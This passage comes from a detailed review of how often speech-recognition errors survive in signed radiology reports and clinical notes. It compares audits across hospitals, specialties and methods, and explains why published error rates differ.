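Errors may be more common in MRI reports than in X-ray reports even without dictation. Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *RadCLARE*, used software to count wording errors in 571,264 finalised reports from a hospital in Wuhan, China. They found errors in 7.6% of MRI reports, 4.3% of CT reports and 1.7% of X-ray reports. The paper's methods do not describe how the radiologists entered their text.

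### Native language

Speech recognition may make more mistakes with speakers whose accents differ from those in its training recordings, but the audits disagree on whether these mistakes remain in signed reports.

Quint's team and Basma's team found no significant difference between native and non-native speakers of English. Basma's co-author Anabel Scaranelo told Diagnostic Imaging that her team had expected one. In Aberdeen, however, non-native speakers had errors in 5.9% of their speech recognition reports, compared with 4.2% for native speakers. In transcribed reports, non-native speakers had the lower rate, 1.8% compared with 2.2%, which suggests that the software caused the difference, not the speaker's command of English. Du Toit and colleagues describe the Aberdeen result as significant, but the percentages correspond to about 25 faulty reports in 425 for non-native speakers and 31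 in 735 for native speakers. Chance could produce a gap of that size, so the significance may depend on an adjustment for other factors.

At Tygerberg, the error rates were 27.6% for second-language speakers and 19.5% for first-language speakers. Du Toit and colleagues conclude that second-language speakers are at greater risk, but they did not report testing the difference. If the rates cover only the 300 SR reports from 2010, about 75 came from first-language speakers, and the difference could be due to chance (P is about .14). If they cover all 600 SR reports from the original study and its follow-up, the difference is harder to attribute to chance. Zoltani also reported more errors among second-language speakers, but his study included few such speakers.

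Accents can cause trouble for native speakers too. Twomey said that the engine in Cork had difficulty with Irish accents and that her colleagues got better results when they pronounced troublesome words the American way.

A modest effect of language is plausible, because the three studies that found a difference all found it in the same direction. Even at Tygerberg, though, first-language speakers' signed speech recognition reports contained errors about twice as often as the department's signed transcribed reports, a gap that better recognition of accents would not have closed.

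### Seniority and a second signature

Du Toit's team, Basma's team and Zoltani's team all found that radiologists' rank or experience had no significant effect on error rates. In Aberdeen, error rates across both methods were lowest for the most junior trainees (2.7%), higher for consultants, who are fully qualified specialists (3.6%), and highest for trainees in their fourth and fifth years (5.2%).

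Nazleen Muhammad Gowdh and Karen Duncan audited reports from late 2012 in NHS Grampian, the health service region that includes Aberdeen. The one trainee in their sample had an error rate of 4%, while the five consultants ranged from 6% to 16%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Long reports prone to speech recognition errors*. The audit seems to have covered 50 reports per person, so the trainee's rate would mean errors in two reports.

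Supervising specialists also sign some trainees' reports. In Quint's study, 18% of the reports with both signatures had a significant error, compared with 24% of those that a faculty radiologist signed alone. The second reader may have helped, but with only 256 reports, the difference could easily be chance. Twomey found that 60% of the errors in Cork were in reports by a trainee and a consultant. She suspected that consultants had changed the trainee's text and not proofread their changes. But we can't tell whether two readers do worse than one without knowing what share of all reports had two readers. If that share was also 60%, the error rates would be about equal.

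Ringler and colleagues found significant variation in error rates among 147 radiologists, with enough reports from each to make chance an unlikely explanation. In small audits, much of the apparent variation may be due to chance. If five consultants all had a true error rate of 11%, their observed rates in samples of 50 reports each would typically span about ten percentage points, which is the spread Gowdh and Duncan found.

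### Practice with the system

Du Toit and colleagues repeated their audit in March 2014, four years after the first. The hospital had upgraded its hardware but not the recognition software. The share of SR reports with an error was 24.3%, almost the same as the original 25.6%. The share with a clinically significant error fell from 9.6% to 6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the 2010 trainees had probably left by then, so the repeat audit reflects the department's experience more than any one person's.

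Momenin and colleagues found that the error rate was 1.5 times as high two years after speech recognition was introduced as it was after three months. They concluded that long familiarity with the software was not enough to maintain report quality, and they questioned the value of its "continuous learning".

Rates did fall in two other departments. At the Mayo Clinic, errors decreased by 4.3% over a 40-month audit that was part of a quality control program. It is unclear whether that means 4.3 percentage points or a relative fall of 4.3%, which would be a much smaller change. Twomey said that Cork's rate dropped from 14% for reports from 2008 to 3% for those from 2011. The article that quotes her also describes the error rate as consistent throughout the period, which cannot be true if it means the same rate. Together, these results give little reason to expect errors to decline just because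 radiologists have used the software for years.

### Newer recognition engines

No audit published since 2023 appears to have counted errors in signed reports that radiologists dictated with a recent speech recognition engine, so it is unknown whether newer engines have lowered the rate of retained errors.

The older audits give only a rough measure of progress. In Grampian, 10% of reports had errors in 2012, compared with 4.8% of speech recognition reports in Aberdeen ten years earlier. But the later audit counted slips as small as "an" for "am". Without these minor errors its rate was 4%, so error rates there seem to have changed little despite a decade of development.

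The improvement was much larger in North Staffordshire. Najran, Watson and Bhalla (2015), in *Education and improved software, can it improve voice recognition errors*, found errors in 127 of 687 reports (18.4%) in the first audit and 13 of 408 (3.2%) three months after a software upgrade. The department retrained its radiologists at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new software. The second sample may also have contained far fewer CT and MRI reports, which would have lowered the rate without any real improvement. That probably wouldn't explain the whole drop, since plain X-ray reports alone had an error rate of 7% in the first audit.

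The largest recent counts come from China and do not separate dictation errors from other errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports written at a hospital in Kunming between March and May 2025, and 4.6% contained an error. Their definition of error included contradictions between the description of a scan and its conclusion, which can occur without a transcription error. A senior radiologist had also reviewed every report as part of normal practice, and it is unclear from the methods whether anyone dictated the reports.

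Pan and colleagues give a similar overall figure of 4.19% for the Wuhan reports of 2022 and 2023, but other data in their paper conflict with it. To test their software, they had experts mark errors in 1,000 reports, which they say were randomly selected from the same set. The experts found 506 errors. The software's reported accuracy of 87.3% is correct only if each error was in a different report, which would mean that about half the sample contained errors. Either the sample was not random or the 4.19% is far too low.

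Tests of speech recognition engines measure errors in the draft before anyone corrects it, so they cannot show how often signed reports contain errors. *Revolutionizing Radiological Analysis* describes a French radiology system built on Whisper, with a word error rate of 17.1%. The software drafts from 2016 in the study by Zhou and colleagues had 7.4 errors per 100 words. The languages and recordings differ too much for a fair comparison, but a newer model evidently does not guarantee a draft with fewer errors.

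### The audits side by side

The table lists the audits that give error rates for SR reports, roughly in order of the reports' dates. If a study also gives a rate for transcribed reports, that rate follows the slash. "Serious" errors are those that could mislead a reader or affect care, but each team defined its own category, so the last column of percentages does not measure the same thing in every row.

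| Place and date of reports | Reports audited | Any error: SR / transcribed | Serious error: SR / transcribed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen, 2002 | 1,887, mixed | 4.8% / 2.1% | None that would change treatment | AuntMinnie |
| Philadelphia, 2006 | 395 | 37% | At most 10% | AuntMinnie |
| Michigan, 2006–2008 | 256, CT | Not reported | 22% or 23% | AuntMinnie |
| Iowa, 2007 | 498, mixed | 9% / 13% | 0.6% / 2% | Health Imaging |
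| Melbourne, 2008 | 1,010, mixed | 11% for X-rays, 36% for others | Not comparable | Chang and colleagues |
| Two radiologists, published 2010 | 200, MRI | 42% and 30% / 6% and 8% | Not reported | Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky |
| Toronto, 2009–2010 | 615, breast imaging | Not reported | 23% / 4% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Cape Town, 2010 | 600, mixed | 25.6% / 9.3% | 9.6% / 2.3% | du Toit and colleagues |
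| Cape Town, 2014 | 300, mixed | 24.3% | 6% | du Toit and colleagues |
| Cork, 2008–2011 | 350, cancer CT | 12% | 3% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Mayo Clinic, 2011–2014 | 213,977, mixed | 9.7% | 1.9% | Ringler and colleagues |
| Grampian, 2012 | About 300, mixed | 10% | 4% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| North Staffordshire, first audit | 687, mixed | 18.4% | Not reported | Najran and colleagues |
| North Staffordshire, after upgrade and training | 408 | 3.2% | Not reported | Najran and colleagues |
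| Burton-upon-Trent, 2016 | 336, mixed | 12.5% | 1.8% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Maryland, date not given | More than 17,000 | 68% | 15% | Health Imaging |

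## Do error rates differ in other specialties?

Few researchers have audited dictated notes outside radiology. Zhou's team reviewed 122 articles on speech recognition in clinical documentation, of which 39.3% came from radiology departments, 8.2% (about ten articles) from emergency medicine and 6.6% (about eight) from nursing. Fewer than a quarter of the 122 articles analysed errors.

### Emergency medicine

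Foster Goss, Li Zhou and Scott Weiner carried out the main audit of emergency notes. Knudson (2017), in *Is Speech Recognition Viable in the ED?*, quotes Weiner, an emergency physician in Boston, as saying they did it because he and his colleagues kept finding errors they could not decipher from context. The team randomly sampled 100 notes from the first half of 2012 that senior emergency physicians had dictated with front-end SR. Two emergency physicians read the notes independently and found 128 errors, with at least one in 71 of the notes.

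Accounts of the audit give different figures for critical errors, but both can be right because they use different denominators. The physicians' blog KevinMD (2016) reports critical errors in 21.1% of the notes with errors (15 of 71, or 15% of the whole sample). Knudson reports that 15% of all errors were critical (about 19 of 128).

The two readers probably had no recordings. KevinMD lists some of the critical errors "with possible interpretations", and a recording would have shown which interpretation was correct. Without audio, they could notice errors like "patient up been admitted for stable gait" but probably missed those that left a plausible sentence. Text alone also makes it hard to tell whether the speaker or the software caused an error. The team blamed more than half of the errors on the speaker's pronunciation, but KevinMD's writer objects that the software sometimes gets clearly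 spoken words wrong.

Even so, the rate is high. With a sample of 100, the true share of notes with an error could be from about 61% to 79%, and the only radiology audit to reach that range was the one from Maryland, at 68%. Critical errors appeared in 15% of the notes, about twice the 7.8% that Zhou and colleagues found in signed notes that a transcriptionist had edited first.

The emergency notes did not have more errors on average, though, with 1.3 each compared with 1.5 in Zhou's signed notes. The errors in Zhou's notes were concentrated in the 42.4% that had any, while almost any emergency note could have one or two. If 128 errors fell at random across 100 notes, about 72 notes would have at least one, which is almost exactly what the emergency audit found. Errors falling at random across Zhou's notes would have affected 78% of them.

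The physicians in the emergency audit were all native English speakers at one hospital, using one vendor's software. Sheila Guston, then president of the transcriptionists' association AHDI, told Knudson that a wider mix of speakers might have produced more errors. Tim Ruff of M*Modal, another SR vendor, pointed out that engines had improved since 2012. Both points are reasonable, but each speaker had a commercial or professional interest in the point they made, and neither offered measurements to support it.

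### Surgeons and generalists

Zhou and colleagues compared specialties that all used the same software, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate audits. They sorted the notes into three groups of specialties and compared each group with all the other notes. The table gives each group's mean errors per 100 words, followed by the mean for all other notes.

| Specialty (notes) | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
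|---|---|---|---|
| General, internal or family medicine (53) | 8.7 / 6.9 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Surgery (63) | 6.0 / 8.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Subspecialties (75) | 7.7 / 7.2 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 |

In the drafts, surgeons had significantly fewer errors (P = .002) and generalists significantly more (P = .02). The signed notes had no significant differences between specialties.

Surgeons' lower error rate may have more to do with what they dictate than how they speak. Drafts of operative notes also had a low error rate, and surgeons presumably dictated most of them. Operative notes tend to follow a set order and reuse stock phrases, which should make them easier for a language model to predict. Length does not explain the lower rate, since surgeons' notes were about as long as everyone else's.

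The signed notes do not show that surgeons and generalists proofread equally well. The gap between them had already closed when the transcriptionists edited the text, and the physicians made too few corrections of their own to show much about anyone's proofreading. The comparison is also imprecise. Judging by the spread of rates in the paper, the margin of error on the difference between surgeons and others is about ±0.2 errors per 100 words, while the average signed note had only 0.3. One specialty could leave 50% more errors than another without the study detecting it.

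With front-end SR, generalists would start with the worse drafts, and they may also spend less time editing them. In a survey of SR users at the two health systems by Zhou's team, clinicians in emergency and general medicine reported spending less time editing than surgeons did. This is weak evidence, because respondents estimated their own editing time and only about 32 of the 245 were surgeons.

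Error rates differed more clearly by document type than by specialty, since signed office notes had significantly fewer errors than the other notes (P < .001).

### Dictation compared with typing

Typed notes also contain mistakes, so an error rate for dictated notes alone does not show whether clinicians would make fewer errors by typing. Experiments comparing the two methods have produced opposite results.

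In *Efficiency and safety of speech recognition for documentation* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2017), 35 emergency department clinicians completed set tasks in a commercial electronic health record, some with keyboard and mouse and some with speech recognition (SR). Tasks took 18.1% longer with SR, according to *Has Speech Recognition Software Advanced Enough for Safe Use with the EHR* (2017), a summary by the patient safety organisation ECRI. The clinicians made 138 errors with SR and 32 without it, or 4.3 times as many.

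Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, repeated the experiment because a poor technical set-up might have hurt the software's performance. They listed 33 problems from the first round, such as voice commands that opened the wrong chart and a record system that lagged or crashed, and changed the set-up to address them. They again used 35 emergency clinicians, 13 of whom had taken part before. The team graded each error by how badly it could affect a patient and separately counted typographical errors, such as missing full stops.

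| Potential harm | First experiment: keyboard | First experiment: SR | Repeat: keyboard | Repeat: SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 13 | 50 | 9 | 43 |
| Moderate | 3 | 21 | 6 | 8 |
| Minor | 16 | 67 | 11 | 86 |
| All graded errors | 32 | 138 | 26 | 137 |
| Typographical errors | 213 | 252 | 86 | 64 |

The changes hardly affected the graded errors. SR was no longer slower for simple tasks, but complex tasks still took 17% longer with it. Typographical errors fell by about two thirds, mostly because the team had switched on a spelling checker and improved the link between the two systems. The clinicians then made fewer typographical errors with SR than with the keyboard.

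In the repeat experiment, all the excess in major errors with SR came from the simple tasks, in which clinicians assigned themselves to a patient and recorded an assessment. They made 35 major errors in these tasks with SR and one with the keyboard. In the complex tasks, which included ordering a test and writing a discharge note, they made eight with each method. Hodgson and colleagues attributed 98 of the 137 graded SR errors at least partly to the technology.

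These counts are not rates of retained errors, because the team included some errors that the clinician went on to correct. The clinicians also used SR to move around the record as well as to dictate, so the counts include information in the wrong field and sections that a clinician skipped. The experiments are better evidence about operating a record system by voice than about the text of a signed note.

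Blackley, Schubert and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to ordinary dictation in *Physician use of speech recognition versus typing in clinical documentation*, the simulation in which ten Boston physicians corrected 59% of the software's errors. Each physician wrote two notes, one dictated and one typed, for each of two fictional outpatient visits. They left 57 errors in the 20 typed notes and 30 in the 20 dictated ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the dictated notes were also much longer, averaging 321 words compared with 181. Per 100 words, the physicians left about 1.6 errors when typing and 0.5 when dictating.

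Most errors in the typed notes were minor misspellings. In the dictated notes, the software caused 26 of the 30 errors. None of them were in a medical term, but some involved negation.

The physicians corrected 92% of their errors when typing (678 of 735) but only 73% when dictating (82 of 112). Typists often notice a typo as they make it, and the typo is usually not a real word. Speech recognition software substitutes real words, which are harder to spot and may appear while the physician is thinking about the next sentence.

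Several differences between the experiments could explain why they disagree:

- **What counts as an error.** The ratio of 4.3 leaves out typographical errors. With those included, the first experiment has 390 errors with SR and 245 at the keyboard, a ratio of 1.6. Blackley and colleagues included misspellings, which made up most of the errors in typed notes. Without them, typing might have come out ahead.
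- **The task.** The Sydney clinicians had to find their way through menus and fields by voice, while the Boston physicians mainly composed text. Hodgson and colleagues themselves suggest keeping the keyboard for navigation and using SR for longer passages.
- **Experience.** The Boston physicians had used SR for at least six months. The Sydney clinicians needed only two hours of SR training to qualify for the repeat experiment.

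The Boston simulation is the better guide to what remains in a finished note, despite its size. Its result also agrees with an emergency department study described in *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*. In that study, typed reports had spelling and punctuation mistakes, and SR reports had no grammatical errors.

Zhou and colleagues compared the 7.4 errors per 100 words in their SR drafts with 0.45 in typed notes from one of their earlier studies. But the typed notes already included their writers' corrections, whereas the drafts were uncorrected. It is fairer to compare the typed notes with the signed SR notes, which had 0.3 errors per 100 words, although a transcriptionist had helped to correct those.

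### Nursing

Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, counted errors before and after nurses corrected their own notes. They asked 70 nurses at three hospitals in Kerman, Iran, to produce admission notes by hand and with two Persian speech recognition programs, one offline and one online. Neither program had a medical vocabulary, so the researchers added more than 500 terms to one and almost 700 to the other. None of the nurses had used this software before.

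Nearly every SR note had an error before correction. The online program averaged 6.8 errors per note and the offline one 4.6. Many of the online program's errors occurred because it dropped words whenever the hospital's internet connection slowed. The nurses removed 95% of the online errors and 97% of the offline ones. Errors remained in 20 of the 70 online notes (29%) and 7 of the 70 offline notes (10%).

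The nurses corrected a much larger share of the software's errors than the Boston physicians did. Their task was easier in some ways because the notes were short (just under 200 words, judging by the error rates) and the researchers had asked them to look for errors. The nurses' result is a good estimate of what people can correct when asked to, but it does not show what they would correct at the end of a shift.

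Only three of the 70 handwritten notes had an error, but this kind of count favors handwriting. If a nurse forgets to write something down, no one can tell from the page, whereas a word that the software drops may leave a broken sentence. The count also excludes illegible writing, one of the main reasons for replacing paper notes.

Another nursing study, *Benchmarking Clinical Speech Recognition and Information Extraction*, tested speech recognition on 100 records of handovers, the briefings between shifts. With the best vocabulary setting, the software got 72.5% of the words right. No one corrected the text, so the study doesn't show how many errors would remain in a signed note.

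The table below includes only documents that someone had corrected. The nurses' notes and the simulated notes were finished but never became official records, so only the signed notes contain retained errors in the strict sense.

| Documents | Who corrected them | With any error | With a serious error | Errors per document | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emergency notes, signed | Physician | 71% | 15% | 1.3 | KevinMD |
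| 59 operative notes, signed | Transcriptionist, then physician | 49% | 7% | 1.9 | Zhou and colleagues |
| 75 discharge summaries, signed | Transcriptionist, then physician | 55% | 8% | 2.2 | Zhou and colleagues |
| 83 office notes, signed | Transcriptionist, then physician | 27% | 8% | 0.6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| 20 simulated outpatient notes | Physician | Not reported | Not reported | 1.5 | Blackley and colleagues |
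| 70 nursing notes, online SR | Nurse | 29% | Not reported | 0.4 | Peivandi and colleagues |
| 70 nursing notes, offline SR | Nurse | 10% | Not reported | 0.1 | Peivandi and colleagues |

The operative notes are the nearest thing to a rate for surgery, but only for surgeons who have a transcriptionist.

### Hospital medicine, pathology and psychiatry

*Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (2018) compares 649 speech recognition drafts of hospital internal medicine notes with the final versions. Nine physicians at two Seattle teaching hospitals dictated the notes into portable devices during ward rounds and edited the text later at a computer. On average, the physicians added 40% of the words in the final notes while editing, mostly new clinical data, assessments and plans. Corrections that affected accuracy involved less than 3% of the dictated words. The researchers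 had not kept the recordings, so they could not identify errors that the physicians left uncorrected.

Editing habits varied considerably among the internal medicine physicians in the study. Some dictated most of a note and then revised it heavily, others dictated a small part and typed the rest, and one dictated everything and changed very little. An average for the specialty would not show these differences. The physician who changed very little may have had a draft with unusually few errors, or may not have checked it.

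The evidence for intensive care and pathology is second-hand. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* cites a study by Peine and colleagues in which intensive care staff documented more accurately by voice than on paper or with a conventional electronic system. Peivandi and colleagues cite a pathology study that found fewer errors in speech recognition reports than in handwritten ones. It is unclear from either summary whether the researchers counted errors before or after correction, so these results cannot be treated as error rates for signed documents.

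No one appears to have published an audit of signed psychiatric notes dictated with SR. Error rates for operative notes are a poor substitute. A psychiatric note consists largely of the patient's own account, which is less predictable than the steps of an operation, and a later reader has fewer test results or images to check a doubtful word against.

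## Why do the published rates differ so much?

Zhou and colleagues found 0.3 errors per 100 dictated words in signed notes, a rate of 0.3%. In Cape Town, du Toit and colleagues found a rate of 25.6% in signed speech recognition reports, but they counted the share of reports with at least one error. By that measure, the rate in Zhou's notes was higher, at 42.4%.

The two figures could describe equally accurate text. Suppose the Cape Town reports averaged 100 words (an invented length) and errors were distributed randomly among them. An average of about 0.3 errors per report, or 0.3 per 100 words, would then leave 25.6% of the reports with at least one error.

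Published rates also depend on what the auditors called serious, what they compared the text with, and which documents they picked.

### Counting words, errors or documents

The same data can produce very different error rates, depending on which errors are counted and whether the rate is per word, per note or per error. Zhou's 217 signed notes had 0.3 errors and 0.02 clinically significant errors per 100 words. At least one error appeared in 42.4% of the notes, and a clinically significant one in 7.8%. Of the errors, 6.4% were clinically significant. All five figures are correct, so a writer who leaves out the unit could give a rate as low as 0.02% or as high as 42%.

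Writers also confuse which reports a percentage describes. According to HealthExec's *AJR* article, nearly 25% of the reports in the Toronto breast imaging study had a major error. That is roughly the rate for the SR reports alone (23%), but the rate across all 615 reports, including the transcribed ones, was 13%.

The error rate per word is hard to convert into the share of documents with errors, because errors cluster in some documents. Zhou's signed notes had 328 errors, or 1.51 per note. If errors occurred at random and at the same rate in every note, 78% of notes would have at least one (1 − e^(−1.51)), but only 42.4% did.

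Longer notes have more room for errors, which explains part of the gap. The dictations averaged 507 words with a standard deviation of 297. Assume that a note's expected errors rise in proportion to its length, and that lengths follow a gamma distribution, a common curve for skewed quantities, with that mean and spread. Its shape parameter is (507/297)², or about 2.9, and the expected share of notes with an error is

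1 − (1 + 1.51/2.9)^(−2.9) ≈ 70%

Also allowing for the lower error rate in office notes reduces the expected share of notes with errors to about 65%. These are rough calculations from the published totals, not results from the paper, but no reasonable assumption about note length would bring the expected share near the observed 42%. Errors clustered in some notes, and the 92 notes with errors averaged 3.6 each.

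A poor recording, a speaker whose speech is hard to recognise, or a misheard name that recurs throughout could fill one note with errors. Some of the clustering of errors must also come from the difference between the two health systems, since one had about three times the other's error rate in signed notes.

Physicians who sign without reading would also produce clusters of errors, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the errors were already clustered before the physicians opened the text. The transcriptionists' versions had 461 errors in 126 notes, or 3.7 per faulty note. In the signed versions, 34 fewer notes had errors, but the average per faulty note barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6. That is roughly what we would see if some physicians corrected their notes thoroughly and others changed almost nothing. If every physician had caught about 29% of the errors in every note, the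 average should have dropped noticeably, because most notes with several errors would have kept some. The counts are net, so new errors and deleted passages could have produced the same pattern.

The Mayo Clinic audit can't show whether errors cluster in certain reports. Ringler and colleagues counted each faulty report once, under its worst error, so a report with ten errors counts the same as a report with one.

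Auditors also have to decide which differences count as errors. The Maryland team counted punctuation, for example, while the Mayo proofreaders ignored it. Audits that check the text against a recording need a rule for harmless differences such as "5 mg" and "five milligrams". *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in ASR Technologies* (2026), which covers speech recognition audits in general, criticises auditors for rarely testing how much such rules change the result, and recommends trying several rules and reporting how much the results vary.

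### Deciding which errors are serious

Two audits of CT reports for cancer patients show how much the rate may depend on what counts as an error. Quint's team in Michigan, which counted anything confusing, found significant errors in 22% of reports, according to AuntMinnie. Twomey's team in Cork, which counted only errors that could significantly alter treatment, found them in 3%. A confusing sentence that the reader can work out will usually not alter treatment, so only the Michigan audit would count it. The radiologists and the software also differed, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

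The definitions don't form a scale from lenient to strict, so we can't use them to rank the results. The Royal College of Radiologists counts an error as major if the report makes no sense. A report that should read "no fracture" but has lost the "no" could easily alter treatment, yet the error would not count as major because the report still makes perfect sense. The error in the Aberdeen report with the "empty-handed dense" liver could count as major, although the radiologists there judged that no error in their sample would have changed treatment.

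Ringler and colleagues define a "material" error in two ways. In the abstract, an error is material if the proofreader believed it altered the interpretation of the report. In the methods, it is material if the proofreader "could not readily determine the intended meaning" from the context. A missing "no" is material only by the abstract's definition. If the proofreaders used the methods definition, the 1.9% rate of material errors mainly measures unintelligible passages.

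Zhou's definition is broad in a different way because it includes errors that might affect only a bill or a lawsuit. Most radiology auditors had no reason to look for those.

### Text, images or audio

A proofreader who has only the text can't grade an error that she doesn't notice, so a lost "no" may be missing from Mayo's 9.7% as well as from the 1.9%. An invented chest X-ray report makes the problem easier to see. The radiologist dictates:

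> Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion. Repeat film in five weeks.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. The signed report reads:

> Heart sighs is normal. Pleural effusion. Repeat film in nine weeks.

| Error | Reader with text alone | Reader with the images | Reader with the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sighs" for "size" | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Missing "No" | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
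| "nine" for "five" | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

The reader with the images can see that there is no fluid, but can't tell from them when the radiologist wanted the next film. The text-only reader might catch the missing "No" if the report also concluded "Normal chest", since the two statements would clash, but this report is too short to contain such a clue.

This report has an error under the rule in the Mayo methods, but not a material one, because anyone can tell that "sighs" means "size". An auditor who had the audio and used Zhou's definition would count three errors and probably call two of them clinically significant.

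Even badly wrong text can look plausible. In one of the drafts that Zhou and colleagues audited, the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5 d" (days), but the software wrote "neck veins are evaluated". In another, the patient "disagreed" with a recommendation, but the draft said the patient "did agree". A reader without the recording or the chart would have little reason to question either.

Checking a report against its audio can't reveal a slip of the tongue, so audio isn't the best standard for every purpose. Quint's team had the images, so its count may include some of these slips as well as software errors. Text-only audits can also overcount SR errors when auditors blame the software for the speaker's own grammar or for words that somebody typed.

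None of the audits checked the same documents with and without the audio, so nobody knows how many errors the text-only ones missed.

### What a second auditor finds

Auditors who have the recording also miss errors. Zhou and colleagues had both annotators mark the same 33 texts. Together they found 329 errors, but only one annotator found 158 of them. They chose the same category for 71.9% of the 171 errors that both found.

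Most of the disagreements were minor. Of the 158 errors that one annotator missed, 126 were small changes to ordinary English words, and that annotator may have seen some of these and rightly ignored them as harmless rewording. The other 32 involved clinical information.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many errors both annotators missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the annotators found about the same number of errors, each found about 250 and caught 171/250, or 68%, of those the other found. If they also worked independently and every mark was a true error, the texts contained about 250/0.68, or 366 errors. One annotator would then have found about two thirds of the errors, and the two together about 90%. The paper reports that each annotator missed 21.7% of the errors the other found, rather than 32%, which doesn't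 fit its counts unless the figure is an average over texts.

An error that one person overlooks is often hard for the next person to spot too. This probably biases the estimate downward, so the two annotators may have missed more than 10% of the errors. Any harmless rewording they marked as an error would bias it upward.

Agreement between annotators matters for the 0.3% rate because the paper's limitations section implies that only one annotator read most of the texts outside the 33 used to test agreement. If one annotator caught only two thirds of the errors in signed notes, the true number would be nearer 480 than 328, and the rate about 0.4 per 100 words. It is unclear whether that applies to signed notes, since the 33 texts included none. The team chose 26 transcriptionist-edited texts and only seven software drafts because errors in edited text are harder to spot. But drafts averaged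 37.6 errors each and edited notes 2.1, so the seven drafts probably contained about four fifths of the errors in the test. The agreement figures therefore mostly describe how well two people find errors in raw software output.

The two physicians agreed on clinical significance in 85.7% of cases. The paper defines this figure as "percentage overlap", which could cover all errors or only those that at least one physician called significant. If it covers only the latter, it is good agreement. If it covers all errors, it is no evidence that the physicians recognised the same serious ones, because only about 6% of errors were clinically significant. Two people who each labelled a random 6% of errors as significant would agree on about 89% of all errors, nearly always because both had said "not significant". The paper gives no statistic that corrects for chance. The physicians settled their disagreements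 by discussion, so the final count of 21 is a joint judgement. They judged only the errors that the annotators had marked, so they could not add serious errors that the annotators had missed.

Two readers can agree closely and still miss errors. The two physicians who read the emergency notes agreed 97.8% of the time, much better than Zhou's annotators. If they worked from the text alone, as seems likely, they would both have missed mistakes that read naturally, and those shared misses would have counted as agreement. In Cape Town one reader looked for the errors, and in Philadelphia Dolin alone decided which were significant, so agreement between readers can't be checked in those audits.

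### Cancer scans and routine films

The Michigan and Toronto teams audited difficult cases that specialists discussed at meetings. AuntMinnie's *Study speech recognition boosts error rates in radiology reports* describes a sample of everything the Aberdeen department reported in seven consecutive days, which would have included many short, simple reports. The speech recognition error rate in that sample was 4.8%.

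A department's error rate can change with its mix of scans, even if its accuracy on each type of scan stays the same. In the hospital that Pan and colleagues studied, the error rates were 7.6% for MRI, 4.3% for CT and 1.7% for X-rays. More than half of the reports were CT, so the overall rate was close to the CT rate, at 4.2%. A hospital with the same three rates but a mix of 80% X-rays, 15% CT and 5% MRI would have an overall rate of 2.4%. The reports in the study may not have been dictated, but the same arithmetic applies to any department.

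Difficult cases can't explain all the high rates. Dolin's 395 reports in Philadelphia were consecutive, not chosen for complexity, and 37% had an error. In Michigan, the radiologist who checked a random sample of 100 of his or her own reports found significant errors in 25%, slightly more than in the cancer sample. One radiologist may be unusual, but the result suggests that the Michigan rate was high more because of the broad definition than because of the cancer cases.

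### Comparisons that hold up

These studies have been hard to combine in systematic reviews. Hodgson and Coiera (2015), in *Risks and benefits of speech recognition for clinical documentation*, kept 23 of 441 articles and found that they varied widely in design and measures. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* included only 14 studies, which were too different to pool, so it describes them one by one. Zhou reports that most error studies in her team's later review gave the word error rate, the document error rate or the mean errors per document, but "rarely all three".

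*Speech recognition for clinical documentation from 1990 to 2018*, a review by Blackley, Huynh and colleagues (2019), gives document error rates from 4.8% to 71% and word error rates from 7.4% to 38.7%. The 7.4% matches the word error rate in Zhou's uncorrected drafts, while the 4.8% and 71% match the document error rates in signed reports in Aberdeen and signed emergency notes, respectively. Comparing the two ranges therefore mixes text from before and after correction, as well as two different units.

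Atiku and colleagues warn against directly comparing the rates they collected, but their list includes a "word error rate" of 97% to 98% for nursing notes. The nurses' uncorrected notes in Kerman averaged at most 6.8 errors each in just under 200 words, or about 3.5 errors per 100 words. The 97% to 98% figure is probably the share of uncorrected notes that contained at least one error.

Ranges can also hide a difference that the individual studies show clearly. *Speech recognition in the radiology department*, a systematic review, gives the share of reports with an error as 4.8% to 89% for SR and 2.1% to 22% for transcription. The two lowest figures both come from the Aberdeen audit, in which SR had more than twice the error rate of transcription. A reader who saw only the overlapping ranges could conclude that SR does as well as transcription in many departments.

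Comparisons within a study are the most reliable, because the same auditors apply the same rules to both sets of documents. Examples are the comparisons of SR with transcription in Aberdeen, Toronto and Cape Town, of the three versions of Zhou's notes, and of X-ray reports with CT and MRI reports at the Mayo Clinic. The documents still have to be alike. Hodgson and colleagues assigned tasks to SR or keyboard at random, so their two groups are easier to compare than those in Cape Town, where radiologists chose their own method. A text-only auditor may also miss more of the software's errors, which are real words, than of a typist's misspellings. If so, text-only audits understate the gap between SR and transcription.

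The rates of 9.7% at Mayo, 10% in Grampian and 12.5% in Burton-upon-Trent can reasonably be compared, since each is the share of a mixed set of radiology reports that had any error. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the auditors treated minor slips differently. Rates of serious errors from different audits shouldn't be ranked unless the audits defined serious errors the same way.

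The emergency notes (71% with an error) can also be compared with Zhou's signed notes (42.4%), but with more caution. The emergency readers probably had no audio, so the true gap may be wider. Even then, the gap would not show how much of the difference came from the lack of a transcriptionist.

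## Which kinds of error survive?

Zhou and colleagues labelled each error in their 217 notes by form (deletion, insertion or substitution) and by content (what the words were about). For example, changing "Rapamune" to "Verapamil" was a substitution involving a medication.

### The form of the errors

The examples below come from the software's drafts. The percentages are shares of all errors at that stage.

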